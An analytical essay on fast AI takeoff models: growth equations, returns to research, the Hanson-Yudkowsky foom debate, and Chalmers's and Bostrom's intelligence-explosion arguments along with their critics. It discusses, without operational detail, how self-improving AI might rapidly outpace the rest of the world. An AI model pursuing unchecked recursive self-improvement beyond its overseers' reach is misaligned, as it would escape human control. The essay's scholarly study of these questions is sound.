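# Are Models of Fast AI Takeoff Detached from Evidence?

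## What fast-takeoff models claim and what their critics object to

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People who expect one disagree about how long it would last. In a fast takeoff, advances that would have taken years at the earlier pace arrive in months or less. Arguments for a fast takeoff usually rely on abstract models, which describe a process with a few quantities and the relations between them and leave out most of the detail. Critics reply that AI research is too messy to describe this way, and that the models have become detached from evidence.

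The argument goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), by the statistician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good reasoned that such a machine could design better machines than people can, and he concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Ord (2026) quotes this passage at the start of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study of the subject.

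Good's "unquestionably" doesn't follow from his definition, which guarantees a machine that designs better than any person but leaves open how much better the next machine would be and how long it would take to build. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, the successor manages a further 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine improves on its designer, but the improvements never add up to more than about 21 per cent over the first machine. Researchers have since built models to work out when the gains compound and when they dwindle like this.

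Writers now use "intelligence explosion" for a large acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing the work of improving AI. Recursive self-improvement is the loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the "singularity" as the hypothesised end state, the intelligence explosion as the process and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism. Ord applies "recursive self-improvement" even to loops that fizzle out, and to cases where humans still do nearly all the work. In that broad sense it already exists, since AI systems help to write the code of new ones, but an intelligence explosion is still a conjecture.

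The definition of a fast takeoff has also changed. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2014 of "minutes, hours, or days", and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2008 of "weeks or less". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) requires only that years of advances be compressed into months or less. An objection to a takeoff lasting hours may not apply to one lasting months.

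### The simplest model

Let A stand for how good AI is, on some scale. The simplest model of the feedback loop is a single equation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^p$$

The left side is the speed at which A grows. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent p fixes how strongly present ability feeds back into further progress. (Ord writes this exponent as r, a letter that most of the literature on AI research keeps for a different quantity.)

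If p equals 1, A grows at a speed proportional to its size, like money at a fixed rate of interest. This is exponential growth, and every doubling takes the same time. If p is below 1, A still grows, but each doubling takes longer than the last; at p = 0, A rises in a straight line. If p is above 1, growth is called hyperbolic. Each doubling takes less time than the last, and the times shrink by a constant ratio, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time and A reaches infinity in the equation at a definite date.

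Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes a real AI system would follow the hyperbola all the way up, since something would stop the process first. Biologists find an exponential useful for describing bacteria in a dish, even though it stops fitting when the food runs low. Ord defends the hyperbola in a similar way, arguing that it could fit for only a short time and still cover a very large range of capabilities.

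So much depends on p, which nobody can measure directly. Modellers usually estimate it from the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times a technology's quality doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If quality doubles once, r is 1. If it doubles twice, r is 2. If total effort must double twice for quality to double once, r is ½.

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and twice as many researchers do twice as much work in a month. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling of efficiency also takes more research than the last, because researchers find the easy ideas first. At r = 1, it takes exactly twice as much research, so the doubled workforce finishes it in the same amount of time and progress continues at a steady pace.

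At r = 2, each doubling needs about 1.4 times as much research as the one before, but a workforce twice the size finishes it in about 70 per cent of the time. If the first doubling took 12 months, the next four would take about 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months. The first ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, would take roughly three years and four months, and the next ten would take a little over five weeks.

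At r = ½, each doubling in software quality needs four times as much research as the one before. The workforce only doubles each time, so each doubling takes twice as long, and the first four take 12, 24, 48 and 96 months. After 15 years the software is 16 times better, and the next doubling takes another 16 years.

Under full automation, p is above 1 exactly when r is above 1, which is why much of the argument has moved to r. Using published estimates, Chan and colleagues get a gentler series than the first one above, with each doubling taking about 76 per cent as long as the last. They add that r must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits, and that no one knows how much progress would come before then. If r is below 1, the loop cannot keep up the pace by itself, but progress can continue while people keep adding researchers from outside the loop.

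### One charge, four complaints

The broadest criticism is that fast-takeoff models are only theory. In a section titled "Sixty Years Without Empirical Validation", counting from Good, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that no system has ever shown sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement. It adds that humans still set the terms of every training loop and that the error of new models has fallen along the established trend with no break.

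Those observations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the models predict a sharp acceleration only once AI does most or all of the research, and in 2025 it was nowhere near that. Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic put the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision at 1 per cent in March 2026 and 26 per cent in August. Both camps should therefore have expected a smooth curve up to 2025. Still, anyone who explains sixty years without a sharp acceleration this way should also say what we should expect to see as AI's share of the research rises.

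Few critics use the word "reductionist", though it would be a natural name for their charge. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard has a web page headed *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, and a manifesto against the singularity was titled *Resisting Reduction Manifesto*. More often, critics object to one particular simplification. Luuk sorts earlier critiques into those about growth assumptions, bottlenecks, and the feasibility of self-improvement, plus sociological critiques. For a model like the equation above, "reductionist" covers four complaints that usually come from different people: it treats intelligence as one number, it uses parameters nobody has measured, its choice of equation determines the answer, and it omits frictions. These complaints need to be considered separately because evidence that answers one may not answer the others.

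The first objection, from the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, is that plotting an explosion of intelligence against time presupposes that minds can be ranked on a single scale. They think any such scale is arbitrary. Someone could list every type of cognitive task, weight them and compute a score, but someone else with equally sensible weights would get a very different number. Current AI illustrates the problem because it is superhuman at some things and oddly bad at others.

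Many modellers get around this by letting A measure efficiency, the amount of work a given stock of chips can do, which can at least be counted. But as Ord points out, the model then describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence. He regards it as something like a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter. Chan and colleagues call it frustrating that nobody knows how to weigh gains in efficiency against gains in capability within a single A.

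Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, raised the complaint about unmeasured quantities on his website, The Technium. Kelly listed five assumptions behind the expectation of superhuman AI and found no evidence for any of them, though he allowed that they might turn out to be true. Two of them correspond directly to assumptions in the model, namely that AI is already improving exponentially and that intelligence has no ceiling. Researchers have since tried to measure r, the parameter that matters most. Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r above 1 for three subfields of AI research, but in two of them the range of uncertainty extends well below 1. This narrows the complaint from a lack of any measurement to measurements too imprecise to show whether the loop would accelerate or fade.

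Ord, who builds such models himself, objects to their equations. Within the family kA^p, anything that grows faster than an exponential must reach infinity at a finite date. This is a property of the family rather than a discovery about AI, and Ord gives other equations whose solutions outgrow every exponential but never reach infinity. Economists tend to regard p = 1 as a knife edge that a real process would hit only by luck, which makes fading and exploding look like the only serious options. Ord replies that this argument depends mostly on the assumed form of the equation. Chan and colleagues also note that economists have validated the equation at growth rates of a few per cent a year, and an intelligence explosion would run far outside that range.

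Luuk, who works in research at the drug company Pfizer, objects that fast-takeoff models leave out frictions, above all the time laboratory experiments take. A more intelligent scientist picks better hypotheses but can't make an experiment run faster. Luuk simulated an agent searching for improvements, in which intelligence affected which hypothesis the agent tried next but not how long each test took. Even an agent that chose perfectly needed 902 units of time to find every improvement when tests were slow, as in physical science, compared with 9.4 when they were fast, as in software. A more intelligent agent's speed advantage over a less intelligent one could never exceed the ratio of their intelligence scores, so an agent scoring 0.9 could be at most nine times as fast as one scoring 0.1.

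This result is useful, but it also comes from an abstract model with some of the same faults. In the model, intelligence is a single number between 0 and 1. The value of 0.1 for an ordinary researcher is an assumption, and the ninefold ceiling follows from it by arithmetic. No agent in the simulation can invent a quicker test. Luuk also grants that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital domains, and AI research is largely digital.

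Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that an AI that rewrites its own code may become more efficient, but learns nothing new about the outside world unless somebody collects new data. This version of the objection does not depend on the speed of experiments. But Heylighen also says that extra computation greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as coding and theorem proving. The objection is therefore stronger against the idea of an all-knowing machine than against the idea of rapid software improvement.

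People who think an intelligence explosion is possible now acknowledge these objections in their writing. Chan and colleagues name four frictions: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes, such as training runs, that take months. For simplicity, however, their calculation of how quickly progress would accelerate leaves out the limits on computing power and data.

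### A trend line is also a model

Defenders reply to all four complaints that people who reject the model still have some expectation about the next ten years, usually formed by extending a trend. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines*, for example, grants that the world economy has sped up sharply in the past, but cites recent trends in economic growth and hardware as reasons to doubt a future explosion. Extending a steady trend, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, amounts to adopting the equation above with p set to exactly 1. That version also has one quantity and no frictions.

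Ord states the defenders' claim modestly: over some substantial part of the path, a hyperbola might fit better than equally simple alternatives such as exponentials. That is a fair standard, and it applies to both sides. The straight trend line has fit past data, but those data come from years in which people did the research, and the two sides disagree about whether the trend would continue if that changed. This reply challenges the use of the trend line as the neutral default, but it gives no reason to think p is above 1. Robin Hanson, an economist who argued with Yudkowsky at length in a volume they wrote with colleagues, would prefer whichever abstraction has already worked on many known cases.

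Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used an ensemble of language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI. They found that optimists and pessimists differed over forecasts and causes but seldom over present facts. For example, Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, agreed on the current state of the technology but disagreed about matters such as how fast capability would arrive. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, reach a similar view by reading the debate as historians of ideas might. They argue that beneath the technical arguments, both believers and sceptics rely on beliefs about how technology has changed and will change.

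### Possible, likely, and when

How much evidence a model needs depends on what someone concludes from it. The argument in Good's paper about machines designing machines supports, at most, the weaker claim that an intelligence explosion could happen. Good also made a stronger claim in the paper, that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not exist within the twentieth century. Superintelligence Record, a website that logs such forecasts, lists that forecast as closed and incorrect. The failed forecast does not weaken the argument that an explosion is possible.

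To show that a fast takeoff is possible, a modeller needs a coherent mechanism and values of r that nobody has ruled out. A vivid story is not enough to show even this. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, an early list of objections and replies, observed that being able to picture a future is no evidence that it is likely or even possible. To show that a fast takeoff is likely, the modeller must also have measured r with some precision, have a reason to prefer this equation to its rivals, and know roughly how large the frictions are. Fisher and Severini find that people in the same camp make claims of different strength. The science-fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued that a transformation was inevitable. Bostrom made it conditional on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, and thought both conditions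 would probably hold.

Predicting a date requires all of that and a good estimate of the present speed, and small errors can change the date a lot. For the loop described earlier, with a first doubling of 12 months, the equation reaches infinity after about three and a half years if r = 2 and a little over nine years if r = 1.2. If r = 0.9, it never reaches infinity. The historian Henry Adams attempted a similar prediction with less evidence. He derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction, extended it to human thought, and in 1909 predicted "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

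## Hanson and Yudkowsky on which abstractions to trust

In a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about when anyone is entitled to carry a pattern from one process to another, as Adams did from coal to human thought. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected the posts along with a live debate from 2011 and a technical report by Yudkowsky. ("Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.)

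Hanson, like Yudkowsky, expected explosive growth. He saw history as long stretches of steady growth broken by rare jumps to a faster rate, most recently with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He thought another jump was likely within a century, and that afterwards the world economy might double every week to every month. When he wrote, it was doubling about every 16 years, so this would be a fast takeoff by most definitions.

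Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a single AI could pull far ahead of everything around it. Yudkowsky expected this to happen within weeks or hours. Hanson put the chance of a hand-coded AI going suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 per cent, and thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10 per cent. Hanson attributed this difference to the abstractions each of them relied on.

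### Test near, apply far

Hanson used the example of a hammer to explain what he meant by an abstraction. You can ignore its colour when working out how much energy it delivers, which depends on its length and the mass of its head, but if you are judging it as a wall decoration, you need the colour and can ignore the mass. No feature is deep or superficial in itself, so in "Abstraction, Not Analogy" he asked only which abstractions suit the question.

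Hanson's rule was that an abstraction should first prove useful on familiar cases, where people can check it. New theories are easy to invent, and a theory about the distant future can be wrong for a long time before anyone notices. He therefore analyzed machine minds using the economics of growth and innovation, which thousands of researchers had spent decades comparing with data.

Hanson also argued from psychology in "Abstract/Distant Future Bias". Nira Liberman and Yacov Trope had reported that people think more abstractly about things that are far away. Students, for instance, were more confident that an experiment would confirm a theory when they expected the experiment to happen later. Hanson inferred that people put too much faith in theories about the far future. Yudkowsky replied that a bias towards a conclusion doesn't make the opposite conclusion true. The research also found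 that distance makes people rely on the overall trend and neglect local departures from it, so anyone who extends the history of economic growth into the age of AI, as Hanson did, is open to suspicion of bias too.

In "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism", Hanson applied his rule to Yudkowsky's theory. Yudkowsky described history as the work of optimisers, mainly natural selection and the human brain, which produce better and better designs while hardly changing themselves. Very occasionally, a product improves the optimiser, as sex did for natural selection and science did for human thought, and progress speeds up. In this view, an AI that could rewrite its own code would improve the optimiser continually.

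Hanson reasoned that if Yudkowsky's scheme was right, the largest accelerations in the past should have come with new optimisers, smaller ones with improvements to optimisers (cells, sex, writing, science), and the smallest with ordinary inventions. He found that, of five dramatic events in the fossil record, perhaps two were improvements to an optimiser and none was a new optimiser. The arrival of humans, farming and industry raised growth rates by similar amounts, although the scheme implies that the arrival of humans should have raised them far more than the other two. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming but can hardly have caused it, since few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much.

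The evidence consists of a few events and, as Hanson admitted, a poor fossil record. But this was the only attempt in the exchange to check the theory against a list of dates.

### A new thing under the sun

Yudkowsky objected in "Observing Optimization" that Hanson had measured the wrong quantity. If a new kind of wolf uses 10 per cent more energy a day and hunts 20 per cent better, it will displace the old wolves, and the same land will then support fewer wolves. Populations can therefore fall as evolution improves the design, so population figures may be a poor measure of how fast designs are improving.

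This defence is open to an objection from Hanson, who asked why we should worry that the next improvement to the optimiser will cause a visible acceleration if earlier ones didn't. He added that if Yudkowsky couldn't connect his abstractions to the historical record, he needed some other data. Yudkowsky answered that it takes much less data to say that growth will speed up than to give its doubling time. That is true, but Hanson has the stronger argument, because Yudkowsky was also claiming that the change would take weeks or hours and happen inside one system, which is much more specific than saying that growth will speed up.

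Yudkowsky is stronger on when past trends stop being a guide. In "The Weak Inside View" he granted that past averages usually beat detailed reasoning for a problem like many earlier ones, such as estimating when a project will be finished. An engineer who knows exactly how every part behaves, by contrast, can plot the course of the first moon rocket before anyone has launched one. But sometimes the causes behind a trend change and nobody can calculate the result. He argued that the best anyone can do then is reason about the causes and accept rough conclusions. For example, the number of transistors on a chip had grown steadily for decades while human engineers designed the chips. If those engineers began to think a million times faster, he would expect chips to improve faster, however long the old rate had lasted. Hanson didn't treat his own trend as a law either, and put the chance that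 it would fail to continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half.

In "Whence Your Abstractions?" Yudkowsky argued that grouping brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI together, as Hanson did, already makes most of the case for expecting AI to resemble the earlier transitions. He contrasted two ways of predicting that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock. One is to note that other people who drank it died. The other is to work out how the poison affects the junction between nerves and muscles, which could give the right answer even for the first person to drink it.

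The example supports Hanson more than Yudkowsky seems to have noticed. A biochemist can make the second prediction because the abstraction has already held for the many other organic molecules chemists have studied. Nobody in 2008 had comparable knowledge of how minds improve minds.

But Hanson's rule has a gap of its own, which Yudkowsky found by looking at a model that Hanson had written in 1998. It used a standard growth equation to describe an economy with machine workers. Yudkowsky complained that the workers in it got cheaper but never thought any faster. He offered a rival model of a civilisation whose chip researchers run on their own chips. Let A be the speed of the chips, and suppose that human researchers would double it every 18 months. Researchers running on the chips get through A months of thinking in each calendar month, so the usual growth rate is itself multiplied by A:

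$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cA \times A = cA^2$$

This is the simplest model from before, with p equal to 2. The first doubling takes 13 months, the next 6.5 and the next 3.25, and A reaches infinity after 26 months. Yudkowsky expected the equation to hold only as long as ordinary chip progress would have remained exponential.

He then asked which of the two models had been better tested by experience. Hanson replied that economists normally combine the number of workers, their hours and their speed into a single quantity of labour, so a model with speed alone leaves a lot out. That is a reasonable defence of the equation, but nobody had tested either model on machine researchers. Hanson's rule excludes entirely new theories, but it includes no limit on how many new assumptions an old theory can take on before it counts as new.

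### Why Engelbart's tools did not run away

The debate included one real case of a loop somebody had deliberately set up. Hanson approached it through an imaginary company, UberTool, which would improve a set of tools, use them to make better versions, and keep the results to itself until it could dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

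Of the people Hanson knew of, Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that computers could make people better at intellectual work, including designing better computer tools. His team built a working hypertext system, and in 1968 showed about a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and email. Engelbart had understood the most important technology of the period years before almost everyone else, and had a skilled team working on exactly the right loop, using computer tools to build better ones. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. As far as Hanson could tell, the tools had never made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

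Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have changed much. Most tools need a few key insights and then thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. If AI is like this, a small group with a brilliant idea will still depend on that larger community.

Yudkowsky thought the loop had covered too little of the work. Software made cutting and pasting easier, but most of the labour of writing happens in parts of the brain that no software could reach. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of that labour goes into struggling with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20 per cent becomes 2 per cent. A team that produces only 1 per cent of the technology it uses also can't speed itself up much, because a 50 per cent improvement in its work speeds up the whole by only half a per cent. And if a 50 per cent boost leads to another of 10 per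 cent and then one of 1 per cent, the total gain stops at about 67 per cent. Yudkowsky thought an AI could do better because it could take over the thinking itself.

Both explanations fit Engelbart's failure, but they lead to different predictions once software begins to do the hidden mental work. Yudkowsky would expect the feedback loop to get much stronger as AI takes over more of the research, while Hanson would expect progress in any one laboratory to keep depending on many small contributions from outside. AI did an estimated 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, so the test of these predictions has begun. However, that figure measures AI's share of the work, not how much faster research is progressing.

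### Returns on reinvested thought

Late in the 2008 exchange, Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving AI would either fizzle out or explode. For it to improve at a pace people could comfortably follow, each gain would have to make the next one harder by almost exactly the right amount, which he thought unlikely. Hanson compared this to a start-up whose founders have studied many models of demand. In nearly all of them, demand grows either much more slowly than the interest rate or much faster. A million-dollar investment would lose most of its value in the slow cases and earn billions in the fast ones, so the founders call it a great investment even if the chance of a fast case is only 0.1 per cent. Hanson objected that very few million-dollar investments have ever earned billions, and that finding models with an explosion in them is little evidence that one will happen.

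The argument therefore needed evidence about the size of the returns. Yudkowsky tried to organise that evidence in "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", the 2013 technical report that closes his volume with Hanson. He asked what an AI would gain if it reinvested its thinking in larger, faster or better-designed minds. Researchers now ask a similar question in terms of r, the returns to research effort.

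Yudkowsky's main evidence was human evolution. He assumed that the selection pressure on our ancestors' brains had been roughly constant. Progress doesn't seem to have slowed, since the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step before it. The human brain is also only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, not a thousand times. He concluded that better brains had not become steeply harder to find, at least up to the human level, and that an intelligent designer should do no worse than evolution's blind search.

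Hanson objected in 2008 that the factor of four was far from enough to show this. The assumption that selection pressure stayed constant is also doubtful, and Yudkowsky himself allowed that selection on brains may have strengthened in the last few million years. If it did, brains could have kept improving at the same pace even as each improvement got harder. There is also no agreed unit for how much better one brain is than another, so the returns can't be quantified. And fossils can't show what happens beyond the human level, which is where an intelligence explosion would take place.

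Yudkowsky's evidence from chips and science is easier to count but no easier to interpret. Chips had improved exponentially, but investment in research and factories had also grown, so the returns on that investment may have been falling. Science had taken on far more researchers without a matching acceleration in discovery, perhaps because discoveries get harder to make. Yudkowsky put more weight on how badly human minds combine. A thousand scientists who talk to one another are not the same as one scientist who has read and connected everything they know. An AI might escape that limit by building a bigger mind, but the history of science contains no examples of such a mind to learn from.

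The report acknowledges its gaps more openly than the blog posts did. Yudkowsky didn't claim to know the return curves, and proposed that each side formally write down its own and say which ones history had already ruled out. He expected algorithms to matter more than hardware, but couldn't rule out an AI built by a large agency using huge amounts of computing power. About the timing, he wrote, "I don't know which decade and you don't know either."

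### How their predictions turned out

Events up to 2026 have settled several of their smaller disagreements. Hanson liked Cyc, a project in which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat and his staff entered facts about the world into a database by hand, and he expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge. Yudkowsky thought a machine could store any number of such facts without understanding any of them. Yudkowsky was right, and developers built today's leading systems without Cyc. He was also closer on whether AI or a computer simulation of a scanned human brain would come first. Hanson favoured the simulation, which he thought would take two to six decades, but in 2026 AI is far ahead.

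The breadth of modern systems also mostly supports Yudkowsky. He argued that a machine with humanlike ability in a field such as biology research would need a mind able to learn many other jobs, just as no economy could make only toasters. He contrasted this with a future full of specialised AIs, which he took to be Hanson's view, though he warned that he might have it wrong. A single language model now writes software, translates and works through proofs.

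The way these systems became broad fits Hanson's view better. He held that human power rests mostly on accumulated content, meaning everything people have worked out and passed on, and less on clever architecture. LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, an index of the debate, lists a 2017 exchange on this point. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero had just mastered the board game Go without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that AI could do without human content, while Hanson thought it proved little because Go is a narrow task. Since then, developers have built the most general systems by training them on enormous amounts of human writing.

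Yudkowsky was wrong about the role computing power would play in AI progress. He guessed that roughly human-level AI could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996. Hanson wrote in 2011 that "AI successes come when hardware costs fall enough to implement old methods more vigorously." The following year, the neural network AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by running a decades-old approach on graphics chips, and developers then spent more than a decade training larger networks on more chips. Yudkowsky's guess could still be true, because it was about the least hardware that ideal software would need, but anyone who had used it to plan for the 2010s would have been badly surprised.

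Hanson also better predicted how much AI projects would share. Yudkowsky looked at the AI projects of 2008, saw designs with almost nothing in common, and concluded that one project's improvements would be hard for another to use. Hanson expected the designs to converge, as they had in most other technologies, and they did. After researchers at Google published a network design called the transformer in 2017, rival companies adopted it for text, images and speech. Yudkowsky was partly right about learned knowledge, because it is still hard to transfer between separately trained language models, except by training one on the other's output. Even so, enough ideas have spread that several companies have systems of similar ability, and no project has left the others far behind.

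Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky gave a firm date for AI, but Hanson accepted the opinion of most older AI researchers that hand-coded AI was many decades away. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he still thought it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, partly because people would know more later. That advice is good only if there is plenty of time, and there now seems to have been less than he thought.

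Yudkowsky's post "Permitted Possibilities and Locality" contains the prediction most central to the debate. In it he listed outcomes that his analysis allowed or ruled out. He allowed that programmers might smoothly raise an AI to average human ability without it improving itself much, but said this would count against him to some degree. He ruled out smooth progress that continued past the level of a very clever person and never became an intelligence explosion. The years to 2026 look a lot like the first outcome, which he thought unlikely. People did most of the work of improving AI systems, and the systems surpassed most human specialists at many tasks in programming and mathematics without any one system getting far ahead of the others. After Yudkowsky's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff of this kind. It is harder to say whether progress has already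 gone further than Yudkowsky's theory permits, because AI systems have only recently begun to do a large share of the research.

### What the record says about the two methods

A correct prediction is evidence for a method only if the method produced it. Hanson's correct prediction about sharing did come from his rule, because he took a regularity that economists had seen in many technologies and applied it to a new one. His faith in Cyc instead came largely from a lesson that Lenat had drawn from a single earlier program, so it did not rest on a well-tested abstraction.

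The brain-simulation forecast is a more serious failure for Hanson because he made it using the method he recommended. He assumed AI would keep progressing at its past rate and compared that rate with trends in the technology that a simulation would need. Then AI researchers largely stopped coding knowledge by hand and began training large networks, and the old rate no longer applied. Yudkowsky had warned against extending a trend after its causes have changed.

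Yudkowsky's method worked well on Cyc and on breadth, where he asked what a mind would have to contain to do the job. It worked badly on compute, where he relied on a theory of what separates humans from chimpanzees. Nobody had been able to test that theory on more familiar cases, and Hanson had warned against relying on such theories. Yudkowsky was wrong about sharing because he ignored his own advice and assumed that a young field would keep looking as it did in 2008.

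None of this gives much support to either man on foom itself. A person could be right about Cyc and wrong about whether an AI can outpace the rest of the world, because the Cyc question depends little on how much an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. The sample is also small, and readers have had to pick most of it out of several hundred pages after the outcomes were known. Yudkowsky might come out ahead if readers scored only how AI would work, while Hanson would if they scored only how the industry would develop.

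## Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion and Thorstad's objections

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned Good's remarks about machines designing machines into an argument with three premises that relied on almost no data. Hanson and Yudkowsky had never reduced their own dispute to a short list of premises, which made it hard for a doubter to say exactly which step was wrong.

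Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. He qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", which covers disasters, shortages, and people or machines choosing to stop. He thought a lack of will was the most likely defeater.

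Chalmers supported the premise that there will be AI by pointing out that brains are machines, which people should eventually be able to simulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. He supported the step to AI+ by noting that engineers can usually improve a program or a training method soon after it first works. He wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, and both premises look more plausible now than they did then. The step from AI+ to AI++ is harder to defend.

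Chalmers's crucial assumption, which he calls the proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves. The machine is then also 10 per cent better at designing intelligent systems. Since it was the best system its makers could design, it can design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to every later machine. If AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, the 49th machine reaches that level.

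Chalmers notes that the thesis only has to hold for one type of system, for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++. His argument also doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence. He restates it for any ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming, provided that the abilities people care about rise along with it. This answers part of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint about ranking minds on one scale. But only evidence could show whether a machine that became much better at programming would also become better at, say, medicine.

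The argument also doesn't specify how long a generation takes, so an explosion in Chalmers's sense could be slow. At two years each, 49 generations would take about a century. A fast takeoff needs an extra assumption about speed, which Chalmers adds. If each machine needs two years of its own thinking time to design the next, and each runs twice as fast as its designer, the generations take two years, one year, six months and so on, and infinitely many fit into four years. He accepts that physics would stop the series before infinity.

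### How quickly the gains can shrink

Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious threat to the intelligence explosion thesis. In his example, each gain in intelligence is half the previous one (10, 5, then 2.5 per cent), so progress soon stalls. The AI researcher Toby Walsh similarly argues in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that a system could improve itself infinitely many times without ever doubling its intelligence.

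Halving is a steep rate of decline, though. The table shows later machines' intelligence as a multiple of the first machine's, if the first gain is 10 per cent and later gains stay the same or shrink.

| Gains, in per cent | After 10 generations | After 50 | After 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (10, 10, 10 …) | 2.6 | 117 | 13,781 | none |
| Shrinking by a hundredth (10, 9.9, 9.8 …) | 2.5 | 45 | 460 | about 17,000 |
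| Shrinking by a tenth (10, 9, 8.1 …) | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Halving (10, 5, 2.5 …) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If each gain is 1 per cent smaller than the one before, the total increase still passes a hundredfold, but after 65 generations instead of 49. If the gains shrink by more than about 2 per cent each time, the total never reaches a hundredfold. So Chalmers needs close, though not exact, proportionality for dozens of generations.

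Chalmers's evidence for this is thin. He suggests that a 10 per cent gain would, if anything, lead to a larger one next time. As an example, he says Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, but designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is one observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It can't show that gains would stay as large later. In the table, constant gains and gains that shrink by a hundredth give nearly the same result after ten generations, but results that differ thirtyfold after a hundred. Thorstad adds that greater intelligence may not bring greater design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still much worse at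 designing intelligent machines.

Chalmers had already conceded some of this in *The Singularity: A Reply*, his 2012 answer to 26 commentaries. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had argued that ever-smaller gains approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument excludes such gains, because a machine counts as the next generation only if it exceeds its designer's intelligence by at least a fixed amount. That answers the logical objection but leaves open whether the next generation could be built. Chalmers admitted that he had no knockdown argument that AI++ was possible. He thought this might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

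Chalmers also relays a parody of Good's argument from a teacher in one of his audiences. A superteacher would surpass every existing teacher, and teaching teachers is one of the things teachers do, so a superteacher could train even better ones and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. The parody barely changes Good's wording, yet people have been teaching teachers for centuries without an explosion. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and that human brains may limit how much pupils can improve. Machine design might be different, but anyone relying on Good's argument has to show that it is.

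### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom gave the argument another form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

I is the system's intelligence. O is what Bostrom calls optimization power, the skilled effort that goes into improving the system. R is its recalcitrance, the effort needed to raise its intelligence by one unit. The formula is true almost by definition, and *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of the book, says that Bostrom never defined intelligence in a quantifiable way. The forecast comes entirely from assumptions about how O and R change as I grows.

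If the system does all the work on itself, O rises in proportion to I. Growth is then exponential if the difficulty, R, stays constant. If R also rises in proportion to I, the two cancel and I grows linearly. Bostrom considered a case in which improvement gets easier as the system gets smarter, with R equal to 1/I, and this gives hyperbolic growth.

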